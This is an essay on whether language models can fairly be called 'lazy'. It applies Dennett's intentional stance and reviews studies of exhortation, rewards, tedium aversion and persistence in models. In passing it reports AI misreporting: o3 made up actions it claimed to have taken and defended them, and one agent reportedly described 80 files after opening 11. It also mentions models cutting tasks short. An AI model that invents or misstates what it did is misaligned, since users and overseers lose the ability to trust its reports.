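Chatbots answer in fluent language, and Reinecke argues in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that people treat language as a sign of agency, the capacity to act for one's own purposes. Even babies who can't yet talk do this, and in studies of infants the ability to communicate often matters more than looking like a person. Reinecke also notes that designers choose whether a chatbot calls itself "I", and that such choices affect how human it seems.

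The wording of a refusal can suggest unwillingness. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human, based on 395 outputs from 50 sources. In one output, GPT-4 apologises and writes that it "won't be able to help". In another, Microsoft's Bing Chat states a motive outright, calling the user annoying and adding, "I don't want to talk to you anymore." The researchers chose outputs that somebody had already described as humanlike or harmful, so the collection shows the range of such language but not how common it is.

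Excuses can also make unfinished work look like laziness. A model that stops after 12 of 60 addresses may add that it did so "due to the length of the list". From a person, this would show that they had noticed the rest of the job and decided to leave it. It would also suggest that they had no better excuse, since the length of the list was the reason for asking. But a model produces its excuse token by token, like the rest of the answer, so the phrase is weak evidence of why the list stopped. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report on OpenAI's o3, which found that the model often made up actions it claimed to have taken, then elaborately justified them when users objected.

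The chatbot's role matters too. Failing to do something is lazy only if others could expect it, and companies sell chatbots as assistants, often for a monthly fee. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* that people give chatbots social roles in conversation, much as they do with one another. Roles bring duties, so someone who sees the model as a hired helper will expect it to do the job properly. Ferrario and colleagues consider a role unwarranted when the system lacks the abilities the role requires. On their view, it could be a mistake to expect a helper's sense of duty from a chatbot, even if it's reasonable to expect a complete list from a product one has paid for.

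Finally, the people who make the systems also use the word "lazy", as OpenAI and aider did during the GPT-4 complaints. Users could reasonably take this as confirmation that a model can be lazy, although the developers may only have been repeating what their customers said.

### Whether users mean it literally

One objection is that people who call a model lazy don't mean it literally. People say that a car is stubborn or that a printer hates them without believing it. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) mentions "fickle computers" and "selfish genes" as examples of the same habit, and biologists who write about selfish genes don't think that genes have motives. Programmers have long used "lazy evaluation" for a method that puts off a calculation until its result is needed. On this view, "the model is lazy" is a short way of saying that it leaves work out, and it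 would be a mistake to read a claim about its motives into the phrase.

Several findings suggest that people can call software lazy without believing it. The ratings of gadgets' minds were low. The Android Authority writer hedged nearly every such remark, for example with "If Claude were a living person". O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which people using a chat assistant to find information commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup. Someone who expects that can hardly believe that the software shirks. Even strong reactions needn't involve belief. Waytz and colleagues report a survey in which 79% of people said they scolded their computer when it misbehaved and 73% said they cursed at it.

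Other findings count against the idea that people attribute minds to gadgets only as a metaphor, though less clearly than they seem to. In the gadget experiment, the researchers told people to take the questions "literally not figuratively", and people still gave unpredictable gadgets higher ratings. In another study, 23 people answered similar questions in a brain scanner and rated the unpredictable gadgets at 2.73 out of 5 for having a mind of their own, compared with 1.58 for the predictable ones. They also showed more activity when rating the unpredictable gadgets in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region people use to think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor".

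The scans can't show whether people mean it literally when they speak of a gadget's mind. As the researchers acknowledge, the same region is also involved in other things, such as processing rewards. A more basic problem is that someone who speaks of a gadget's mind as a metaphor also has to think about minds, and might show the same activity. The averages also don't reflect large differences between people, since four of the 23 gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

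People may think of chatbots differently from alarm clocks. Reinecke describes a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. This is a much stronger claim than that a gadget has a mind of its own, and people who believe it may also be ready to believe that a chatbot dislikes work. But "some degree" can be very little, and a person could think that ChatGPT has experiences without thinking that it finds long lists tedious.

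The distinction between literal and figurative may also be too simple. Waytz and colleagues place anthropomorphic beliefs on a scale from weak metaphor to firm conviction, and expect the wish for understanding to strengthen all of them alike. Ferrario and colleagues allow that people who attribute human qualities to chatbots may believe the chatbots have them, or may treat the chatbots as if they do because it is a practical way of dealing with them. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a well-known account of how this practical approach could work.

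How a user expects a model to behave next is probably better evidence of what they mean by "lazy" than the word itself. Someone who means only that a model leaves things out has no reason to expect it to do better on a more interesting task, or to stop cutting corners if it feels appreciated. Matthew Wensing's remark about tedious work implied such a prediction, and he could have meant it seriously even if he would have laughed at the suggestion that GPT was bored.

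## What the intentional stance commits a speaker to

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of a chess computer to develop his account of belief and desire. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent could use to predict the computer's next move.

People who take the physical stance predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could find a computer's next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits, but nobody could finish the calculation. People use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

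People who take the design stance predict what a thing will do from how its parts are meant to work, assuming nothing breaks. A typist knows a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, without knowing what is inside the typewriter. Someone who knew the chess program could likewise work out its next move from its instructions. But Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

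Under the intentional stance, a chess computer's opponent assumes that it has certain information, such as where the pieces stand, and certain goals, such as checkmate. She then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it. It is a small step to call the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires", but her prediction is the same with or without those words.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. So a player who says that the computer wants her bishop commits herself only to expecting it to move as a player who wanted her bishop would, and takes no position on whether it feels anything.

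### Laziness as a correction

The intentional stance assumes that the system is rational, so "lazy" fits into it oddly. A user who sends a chatbot 60 addresses and treats it as a rational helper will expect 60 back, and will think of laziness only when he gets 12. Dennett observed that when such a prediction fails, people seldom decide straight away that the other party is irrational. They first suppose that it lacked some information or weighs its goals differently than they thought. The user could conclude that the model misunderstood him or, if he calls it lazy, that it understood but gave saving effort more weight than finishing the list.

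People can easily make too many corrections of this kind, because almost any behaviour will fit some combination of beliefs and desires. In attributing desires to animals, Dennett relied on the needs that natural selection has given them. One could guess that even the inhabitants of a distant planet avoid what harms them, and probably also that they avoid wasting energy. A language model doesn't get hungry or tired, and its developers trained it to satisfy requests, so a user can't assume on similar grounds that it dislikes effort and has to look for evidence of that dislike in its behaviour.

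### The queen that came out early

In one of Dennett's best-known examples, a programmer criticised a chess program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such rule, but its ordinary methods of choosing moves happened to favour early queen moves. The description was still true of its play, and an opponent could use it by attacking the exposed queen with less valuable pieces and developing her own position while the queen retreated.

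Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained how such a description can be true. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones, with varying amounts of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A picture with few errors can be described in far fewer by giving the rule and listing the exceptions. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the complete list. One can shorten the description further by leaving out the exceptions and saying "stripes, with 25% noise", but it will then sometimes be wrong about a dot.

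Attributing beliefs and desires to people shortens the description of their behaviour, and it doesn't require a sentence in the head for every belief. Dennett argued that a system can follow a rule of thought without containing a statement of it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics.

"Lazy" could be a description of this kind. Suppose a developer read a model's system prompt and training examples and found no instruction to skip work. Users who call the model lazy could still be right, just as the chess programmer could be right about a program that had no such rule. The description is also useful because a user who remembers that a model is lazy doesn't have to remember forty separate unfinished answers.

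But the chess description is more specific. It picks out one piece and one stage of the game, whereas "lazy" leaves open which tasks the model will cut short, and by how much. Calling a person lazy also implies that others could fairly expect the work and that there was no good excuse. These are judgements about the omission, and they don't help to predict the next one. The implied motive could help, if it means that the system counts effort against doing a task, whether or not it feels anything.

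### The argument that a model is literally lazy

Dennett's view suggests an argument that some models really are lazy in this limited sense:

1. If attributing an attitude to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and economically, the system has that attitude.
2. Attributing an aversion to effort to a language model predicts its omissions reliably and economically.
3. So the model has an aversion to effort.

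The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but how much it commits a speaker to depends on which of Dennett's accounts one uses. In 1971 he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and added that this doesn't mean it really has them. By 1991 he called beliefs real as long as ascribing them predicts behaviour well, though he left it to others to decide whether this made him a realist.

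#### Must something inside the model do the wanting?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have rejected the claim that successful prediction is enough. On Dennett's account of Fodor's view, beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. By this standard, a lazy language model would need an inner state that plays the part of wanting to avoid work. For example, the network might keep track of how much of the task remains, and become more likely to stop when more remains. Researchers could look for such a state, since they can read every number in a network.

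Dennett replied that a clear pattern can come from a messy process. He made another set of pictures by scattering dots around five positions, then repeatedly recolouring small groups of neighbouring dots to match the majority in each group. This produced stripes much like those in the first set, though no step printed a stripe. Someone who looked closely could tell the two kinds apart, but it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both "stripes". Similarly, many small habits a model picks up from training text could add up to something that looks like an aversion to effort.

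The "winter break hypothesis" of 2023 proposed that ChatGPT did less work in December because it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. If this were true, Fodor could say that the model was copying people's reluctance without having any. Dennett could say that if supposing the model slackens before the holidays predicts its answers, there is nothing more to discover about whether it really does. Dennett's answer is enough for a user deciding when to send a long request. A developer who wants to get rid of the habit needs to know whether it comes from an inner aversion or an imitation of one, because what removes the first might not remove the second.

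The philosopher Keith Frankish raises a related doubt. Jessica, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on a statistics blog, reports his view that much of what people do besides talking supports what they say, whereas nothing similar supports a language model's opinions. This seems right for a chatbot that only writes text. It is less clearly right for an agent that opens files and runs programs, since the number of files it opened is evidence independent of what it wrote about them. If the story of the agent that reported on 80 files after opening 11 is accurate, its report conflicts with its conduct, as a shirker's would.

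#### A stricter test that stays outside the model

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a self-described ally of Dennett, thought Dennett had made the intentional stance too easy to adopt. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett was willing to apply it even to a thermostat, which closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett proposed a stricter test than successful prediction, one that still doesn't require looking inside the system. Under this test, which he called the unity condition, talk of wants and beliefs is legitimate only when it unites behaviours that otherwise have nothing in common.

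His example is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single rule linking that stimulus to that movement describes everything it does, so there is no need to say that it wants food. Another animal might stalk, dig or wait, depending on the circumstances, but each behavior is likely to get it food. An observer can predict that it will go after a rabbit without knowing how it will do so.

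By this standard, a model that always stopped after about twelve items wouldn't be lazy, because "it stops after about twelve items" would fully describe its behavior. The five kinds of unfinished work that users complain about seem to fit the description better. No rule about length explains why a model would cut a list short, leave a placeholder in a program, tell the user how to do a job instead of doing it, and report on files it never opened, but an aversion to effort would explain all of these.

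However, the examples span about three years and come from different companies' models. User disappointment may be all they have in common. To meet Bennett's condition, a single model would have to cut its work short in several of these ways, and do so more often as the work increased.

It's also unclear what effort is for a model. A person finds some sentences much harder to write than others, but a model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether it's in a postcode or a poem. If effort means the number of tokens, an aversion to effort is hard to distinguish from a preference for short answers. If it means something like tedium, a lazy model would avoid dull work more than interesting work of the same length.

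#### Could a design description do the same job?

Someone could accept Dennett's standard of reality and still deny that "lazy" meets it for models. Dennett held that design-stance predictions are generally more reliable than intentional ones where the two conflict, but usually take far more effort to work out, which is why people fall back on the intentional stance against a chess computer. For unfinished answers, a design-stance prediction can take very little effort. "This model stops after about a dozen items" is as easy to remember as "this model is lazy", and it also gives the user an approximate number of items to expect.

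Bennett quotes Dennett as accepting that a very simple mechanical explanation of a system's behaviour, once confirmed, counts against the fancier account. Dennett also wrote in 1971 that as people discover more flaws in a system's rationality, their intentional predictions become cumbersome, until they drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance. A user who says that a model is lazy except with poems, and more so with lists, but not when asked for ten items at a time, is partway through this process.

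A defender of "lazy" can answer with another of Dennett's examples, in which Jones and Brown bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown works hard at a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Jones may even do better by making more bets. "Lazy" could be a similarly simple pattern, useful despite its errors. It applies to any chatbot, and users can act on it without knowing the system prompt, output cap or training, most of which providers don't publish.

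This answer works against complicated design descriptions but not against simple ones, which users can also learn from a few answers without inside information. The defender would have a stronger case if "lazy" carried over better from one kind of task to another. Someone who thinks a model is lazy can predict how it will handle 80 files, while someone who knows only that it stops after a dozen items cannot. Whether that prediction would be right is an empirical question.

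### The case for taking the stance towards chatbots

Several recent writers argue that the intentional stance is more than an option with chatbots. Users talk with a language model much as they would with a person, and *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that neither of the other stances is the best framework for this. By contrast, the essay says, the claim that a hammer wants to hit nails adds nothing to knowing what hammers are for, and the same goes for most programs. Jessica quotes Frankish's stronger claim that a chatbot nobody could view as an intentional system would be "completely useless".

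The intentional stance works for most of what happens in a conversation with an AI system. A user who writes "make the second one shorter" expects the model to work out which paragraph he means and what he wants done with it. In practice, nobody could predict the model's reply by doing the network's arithmetic themselves.

But this supports the stance as a whole, not every attitude someone might attribute by taking it. As Jessica explains, Frankish thinks one desire is enough, the desire to play the game of human-like chat. Training gave the model that desire, and one can predict a great deal from it. A good player of this game might sometimes write "and so on for the remaining entries" because people do. The omission would then be part of playing the game well, and the user could explain it without attributing to the model a further desire to save effort.

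The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1983 that anthropomorphism can be a good idea when it expresses something that can't be said as conveniently another way. "The dog wants to go out" easily meets this test because it covers scratching at the door, whining and fetching the lead. "The model is lazy" meets it only if it covers more than "the model leaves things out", which is just as convenient to say.

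### Whose laziness is it?

A chess computer has one program playing one game, so when someone says "it wants to get its queen out," it's obvious what "it" refers to. A user who calls a chatbot lazy might mean the trained network, which is the same for everyone who uses that model. Or he might mean the assistant, a character that post-training taught the network to play, or only the conversation he is having.

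Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 understanding a chatbot's human-like behaviour as role play. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) recommend this view in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* because it treats behaviour such as deception as something a model simulates in a given context. They warn that researchers often take deceptive answers as evidence of a trait of the whole model.

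When someone calls an AI system lazy, it can be unclear whether they mean the network or a character it produces. If a user asks for a story about a clerk who skips half his work, and the model writes the whole story, the clerk is lazy but the assistant isn't. If the assistant regularly cuts long lists short, but the same network writes them out in full when it plays a meticulous archivist, then "lazy" describes the assistant but not the network, much as an energetic actor can play an idle man.

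The comparison with an actor has a limit, though. If an actor plays a lazy waiter in a real restaurant, the customers still go hungry. A user who gets only 12 addresses is also left short, whether the laziness belongs to the network or to a part it is playing.

Sometimes "lazy" describes a single conversation but not the model. When Claude refused to help the Android Authority writer with a story and then agreed to the same prompts in a new chat, the network was the same both times, so any resistance was due to the first chat or to chance. One abridged answer can also make another more likely in the same chat. A user who thinks "this chat has got lazy" may therefore predict its next reply correctly, but the description may not predict replies in a new chat the next day.

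The distinction affects what to do about the laziness. A user can leave a lazy conversation by opening a new one, and may be able to change a lazy assistant by giving it another role. If the network cut its work short in every role, the user would need a different model, or the developers would have to retrain this one.

### Does the vocabulary narrow research?

Language technology researchers increasingly use terms for human traits to describe systems. Ibrahim and Cheng used a program that estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". In a large archive of papers in the field, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022.

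Ibrahim and Cheng object that terms like "sycophancy" carry assumptions about what to try next. Researchers who use that word for a model's excessive agreement may try to fix it with prompts about independence and self-assertion, as if they were coaching a timid employee. Ibrahim and Cheng would like researchers to look also at the training data, post-training, and how reinforcement learning (training by reward) shifts the model's answers. Similarly, someone who thinks a model is lazy might urge it to work harder and never check how long the example answers in its training were.

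Calling a model lazy can lead people to look for a remedy in its motivation, but it doesn't always. The developers of aider called GPT-4 Turbo lazy, and their remedy was a different format for its edits. Ibrahim and Cheng credit human terms with inspiring some successful methods, such as having models reason step by step, and they want researchers to use other approaches alongside those terms.

### What a useful attribution must do

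In a play by Molière, a doctor says that a powder puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which explains nothing. According to Dennett, the psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that all explanations in terms of beliefs and desires were empty in this way, because they can be fitted to any behaviour after the fact. The explanation "the model left out half the list because it's lazy" is certainly empty if the missing half is the only evidence of laziness.

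Dennett agreed that such talk can't explain intelligence, since it takes intelligence for granted, but he denied that it is always empty. One of his examples is a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar for food. If someone moves the bar an inch farther away, a person who thinks the mouse has only learned a sequence of movements should expect it to press its nose into empty air. A person who thinks it wants the food will expect a fifth step.

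Calling an AI system lazy is useful only if the description leads to correct predictions about cases unlike those that prompted it, and some of these predictions differ from those of a simpler description. The table compares what two users might expect after seeing a model return 12 of 60 addresses.

| New request | "It's lazy" | "It stops after about a dozen items" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 addresses, in batches of ten | Some batches still come back incomplete, since the total work is the same | Every batch is complete |
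| 60 jokes of about the same length | More than 12, if jokes are less tedious | About 12 |
| 10 addresses, each to check against several sources | Some checks missing | All ten done properly |
| The 60 addresses again, with a note that a lot depends on them | More of the list, because finishing now counts for more | About 12 |

The predictions in the middle column are weaker than they look, because a defender of the laziness description could explain away almost any result. If the jokes also stopped at 12, the defender could say that perhaps the model finds jokes tedious too. Dennett thought that one can refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders into increasingly far-fetched excuses like this. To avoid making them, someone who calls a model lazy has to decide in advance what would count as evidence against laziness.

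A useful attribution must also suggest a remedy that works for the reason the attribution implies. If "please do all 60" produces a full list, that isn't yet evidence of laziness, because the request may have been unclear before. The evidence would be stronger if raising the stakes helped even when the instructions were already explicit, and helped most with the dullest tasks. The chess programmer's remark would pass this test. An opponent who heard it could decide to chase the queen, which is a good plan only against a program that brings its queen out early.

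## How well the laziness description predicts behaviour

A manager who thinks a clerk is lazy, meaning that he holds back because he dislikes effort, expects a firm word or a bonus to get better work out of him. The clerk should neglect a dull job more than an interesting one that takes just as long, and he will probably slacken before the holidays. He is also likely to leave out more when he has more to do and when he works later in the day.

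Researchers have tested most of these expectations on language models, though often in order to answer a different question.

A correct prediction counts in favour of "lazy" only if someone who attributes no motive to the model would have expected something else.

### Telling the model to try harder

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether urging a model to perform well improves its work. They had seven models write persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The models included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but not the most capable models of 2026, which would have cost too much. Each prompt presented the task as an entry in a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a healthcare project at a children's hospital if the entry won. Half of the prompts also ended by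 emphasizing that the competition was important and that the model needed to perform well.

Three other models judged the entries in pairs, without knowing which was written after an exhortation. Excluding ties, the exhorted entry won 76.8% of the time, where 50% would mean the exhortation had no effect. The gain was statistically significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The win rate was highest for essays (84%) and lowest for translations (62%).

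After an exhortation, essays were about 17 words longer on average and failure reports about 66 words longer, and both contained more rare words. Another model rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the failure reports' recommendations as more concrete. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, which may explain part of the gain. Translations probably gained least because the original text leaves less room for elaboration.

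Exhorting models does help, then, but that doesn't mean they had been holding back. A decorator who is told that a room has to be perfect may add a third coat of paint because he has learned what the customer wants, but he wasn't shirking when he planned on two. An exhortation partly describes the answer the user hopes for, and a model can follow that description like any other.

Another of Zhou and Ackerman's experiments supports this reading. They ended some prompts by telling the model that it was a "world-class" essayist or translator, and others by telling it that it was a "skilled" one. The "world-class" entries won 61.2% of the time, with a clear gain in 10 of the 28 combinations. Neither version included a request for more effort or a reason to make any. If changing the description of the writer can improve the writing, then improvement after an exhortation is weak evidence that the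 model was making too little effort before.

A defender of "lazy" could reply that the plain prompts had already told the model that judges would pick the best entry, so the exhortation added only pressure, which is what one uses on a shirker. This is a fair point against the decorator comparison. But the model receives both pressure and information as words in the prompt, and saying twice that quality matters could have more effect than saying it once, even if the model doesn't weigh the effort involved.

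The result also says little about lists that stop halfway, because Zhou and Ackerman compared the quality of finished texts.

### Offering a reward

Offering a reward is a cleaner test of laziness than urging the model to try harder, because the offer doesn't tell the model how to do the task. This test also fits psychologists' finding that people are less likely to avoid demanding work when they have an incentive to do it.

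Zhou and Ackerman first measured each model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. The outcomes included saving a number of people from a given country and enacting a given government policy. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of other choices they had set aside. They then ran the writing competition again, but this time the sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

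The entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman excluded ties from this percentage, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear gain. The models did not reliably do better when the two outcomes were further apart in their ranking, although the tenth of comparisons with the widest gap had the highest win rate, at 57.3%.

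The models could have done better. Entries written for a favoured outcome were no better than those written for the children's hospital without an exhortation, and entries written with an exhortation were easily better. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either. Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable benefit on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

A defender of the laziness description could object that a lazy clerk wouldn't type any faster for a charity, even one he approved of, because he wants a bonus for himself. But nobody knows what a bonus for a language model would be, and the model's choices were the only evidence of what it wanted. If those choices don't reveal its wants, the defender has to name something else that it would work for. Otherwise, calling the model lazy predicts nothing about how it responds to rewards.

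*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on more than 1,300 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. Some tasks came after a sentence promising a $1,000 reward for success. Others came after discouragement, such as a statement that the task was probably too hard for the model and "there is no point in trying hard". Another model scored the answers for quality and apparent effort.

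Monetary incentives did not improve the answers uniformly. Some models did slightly better with some kinds of encouragement, and the gains were more in apparent effort than in quality. Threatening a loss of money had more effect than promising a gain for every model except Llama 3.1, and it consistently made answers longer. A 2025 report from the Wharton business school, co-written by Ethan Mollick, found that promising models tips or threatening them generally did not significantly change their scores on hard test questions.

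Discouragement had a much more reliable effect. When Nahum and colleagues told the models that a task was meaningless, all five gave shorter and worse answers that the judge scored lower for effort, and telling them that it was futile had a similar effect. A disheartened worker might respond the same way, but so should a model that follows instructions, because "there is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction not to try hard. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models were reluctant or obedient.

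When Nahum and colleagues offered models two tasks and attached a monetary reward to one, the models did choose that one more often. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Users who complain of laziness have usually assigned the model a task rather than offered it a choice, and the evidence for an effect of reward is weakest for performance on assigned tasks.

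### Trying again for a favoured cause

Contrary evidence comes from an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro access to a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send a small sum to a named recipient. The tool for sending money always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up, in 50 runs for each recipient.

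All three models tried more often for some recipients than for others. Betley and colleagues also asked the models, separately, to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient. Models tended to be more persistent for recipients they rated higher, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini were most persistent when they could choose the recipient themselves. In that condition, Gemini was still trying in 68% of its runs when the researchers cut it off at 300 turns, after about 149 attempts.

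This looks like a worker who puts up with more trouble for a cause he cares about, and it fits a system that weighs effort against results. It may matter that a donation was the direct purpose of the Bitcoin task, whereas the writing competition attached a good outcome to an unrelated piece of writing. People can also care about what a job achieves without caring much about what they get for doing it.

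However, the models may have given up early on some recipients out of caution. GPT-5.5 refused outright to send money to American political campaigns in nearly every run, and to the Chinese Communist Party in 16 of 50 runs. Betley and colleagues left refusals out of their counts, but a model that often refuses a request may also stop sooner when it does accept. Its low rating of the donation and its low persistence could both come from training to be careful with politics.

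Persistence isn't the same as diligence, either. In one run that Betley and colleagues report, Claude tried three times to send money to an animal charity, waiting longer between attempts, then explained that no money had left the wallet and asked the user whether to continue. Few users would call that lazy, and many would prefer it to 149 attempts. Even if the models did try harder for causes they favoured, the experiment would support the claim that they work harder for what they like, which a person can do without disliking effort in general.

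### Dull work and interesting work

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the idea behind Matthew Wensing's complaint about tedious work. The study offered 20 models from ten companies a choice between two lists of the same kind of job, one twice as long as the other. Each model had to state its choice and then do the work.

Three of the jobs were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, composing one-sentence metaphors, and inventing funny meanings for acronyms. For most jobs, the choices ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160. Metaphors take more words per item, so their choices ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model made 900 choices.

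A model with a simple preference for short answers would pick the shorter list in every job. To separate that preference from an aversion to tedium, Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative jobs at the same length of output. For each model and job, they fitted a curve to the choices:

P(chose shorter) = σ(a + b · log₂ T)

T is the average number of tokens that the shorter list took, counting any reasoning. The researchers chose a and b to fit the curve to the model's choices, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths that the model typically produced, then subtracted the average for creative jobs from the average for tedious ones. If a model picked the shorter list 70% of the time for tedious jobs and 50% of the time for creative ones, its gap would be about 0.2.

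The gap was usually positive, which Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion. It tended to be larger in more capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Among nine models that always reason before they answer, the correlation between the index and the gap was 0.83. Among nine that answered without reasoning, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance in a group that small (p = 0.10). The correlations stayed positive when the researchers replaced the index with six other measures, ranging from 0.50 to 0.90 for the models that reason.

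This is the best evidence for the laziness description, because it is hard to explain as obedience. The prompt left the choice open and didn't favour short lists of temperatures over short lists of metaphors. Wang and colleagues also point out that AI companies have a strong incentive to want models that do tedious work, since customers will pay for it. They suggest that the aversion emerged unintentionally, but they had no access to base models, so they couldn't test when in training it appeared.

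Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They equated effort with tokens, but effort in a model might be something else, or might not exist. They had no human results to compare with, and all the prompts were in English. Recent models can often detect that they are being tested, though they think this matters less here because it isn't obvious which choice a tester would want to see.

The model may have been avoiding errors, which the design doesn't rule out. Each tedious job had answers that anyone could check, so a list of 160 temperatures gave the model 160 chances to be wrong. The creative jobs had no such answers, and a weak metaphor wouldn't count as an error. Because training often rewards correct answers, a model could have learned to prefer tasks with fewer opportunities for error. That would produce the same gap without any aversion to dullness. Testing a boring job with no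 wrong answers, or an enjoyable puzzle with only one right answer, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Picking the shorter list wasn't lazy, because the models didn't have to pick the longer one, just as the card players didn't have to pick the harder deck. Users want to know whether a model that would have picked the shorter list also cuts the longer one short when it has no choice. The gap doesn't show this, because it only measures which list a model picked.

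A general aversion to work also fits badly with what the same models did without instructions. Wang and colleagues told them that they had some free time and gave them a computer terminal and web access. More capable models tended to make more tool calls in a session (the correlation with the capability index was 0.65). Some drew pictures of mathematical objects, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The models that most avoided long lists of conversions were also among the busiest when left alone, so "averse to tedium" describes them better than "lazy" does.

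Asking models about their motivation produces a similar pattern, but weaker evidence. The five models in Nahum and colleagues' study rated their motivation low for repetitive tasks and higher for technical ones, and they tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings correlated only weakly with the length of the answers (0.18 to 0.30) and more strongly with their quality (0.33 to 0.41). However, the tasks included some that a chatbot can't do, such as physical actions, and a model could rate such a task low and do badly at it because it lacked the ability.

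Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people to judge 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical person would be, and others how motivated an AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated about equally well with both sets of estimates (0.47 and 0.39), although the two sets were unrelated. Imagining how a person would feel about a task can therefore help predict how a model will rate it, but it seems an unreliable way to predict how much of the task the model will do, because ratings were only weakly linked to length.

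### Slowing down in December

The winter break hypothesis is that ChatGPT had learned to do less in December, as people do. This could be true only if the model had some indication of the date, which its system prompt provided.

In December 2023 the developer Rob Lynch posted on X a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when its system prompt gives the date as December. He sent it the same coding request 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, and he reported the difference as statistically significant. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo replied that he had tried to reproduce the result and found no significant difference.

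Even if Lynch was right, the effect was small. His December answers were about 5% shorter, and an answer can be that much shorter without leaving anything out. By comparison, a list that stops at 12 of 60 addresses is missing 80% of its entries. Lynch also tested only one request, so his result might not hold for other kinds of task.

The timing of the complaints doesn't fit well either. Altman was still announcing a fix for laziness in February 2024, and the user who called Perplexity lazy did so in August 2026. Many people take August off, but almost any month could be a holiday somewhere, so a fair test would have to name the slack periods in advance and check that answers recovered after them. Even if they did, the slump could be a habit copied from human writing rather than a sign of reluctance.

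### More demands and longer conversations

A lazy worker would probably skip more tasks when given ten than when given two, and models also miss more when users ask for more. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues, who found that a model's chance of following every instruction in a prompt fell steeply as the number of instructions rose. GPT-4o followed all ten instructions in a prompt only about 15% of the time.

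A fall like this can happen without the model trying less as the list grows. Suppose it follows each instruction with the same probability p, however many there are, and independently of the others. It then follows all n instructions with probability pⁿ. If p is 90%, it follows all of 5 instructions 59% of the time and all of 10 only 35% of the time. Ma and Liu take the lower figure of 15% as a sign that errors compound, but that conclusion depends on p being 90%. A model that followed each instruction 83% of the time would follow all 10 about 15% of the time, with no compounding.

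"Lazy" instead predicts that p itself falls as the list grows. Someone could test this by measuring the share of instructions a model follows in prompts with 2, 5, 10 and 20 of them. Ma and Liu didn't vary the number in steps, but two of their GPT-4o answers allow a rough comparison. One covered three of the five requested topics in quantum physics (60%), and the other gave five of the eight requested challenges in AI alignment (63%). Two answers prove very little, but these don't show the share falling as the list gets longer.

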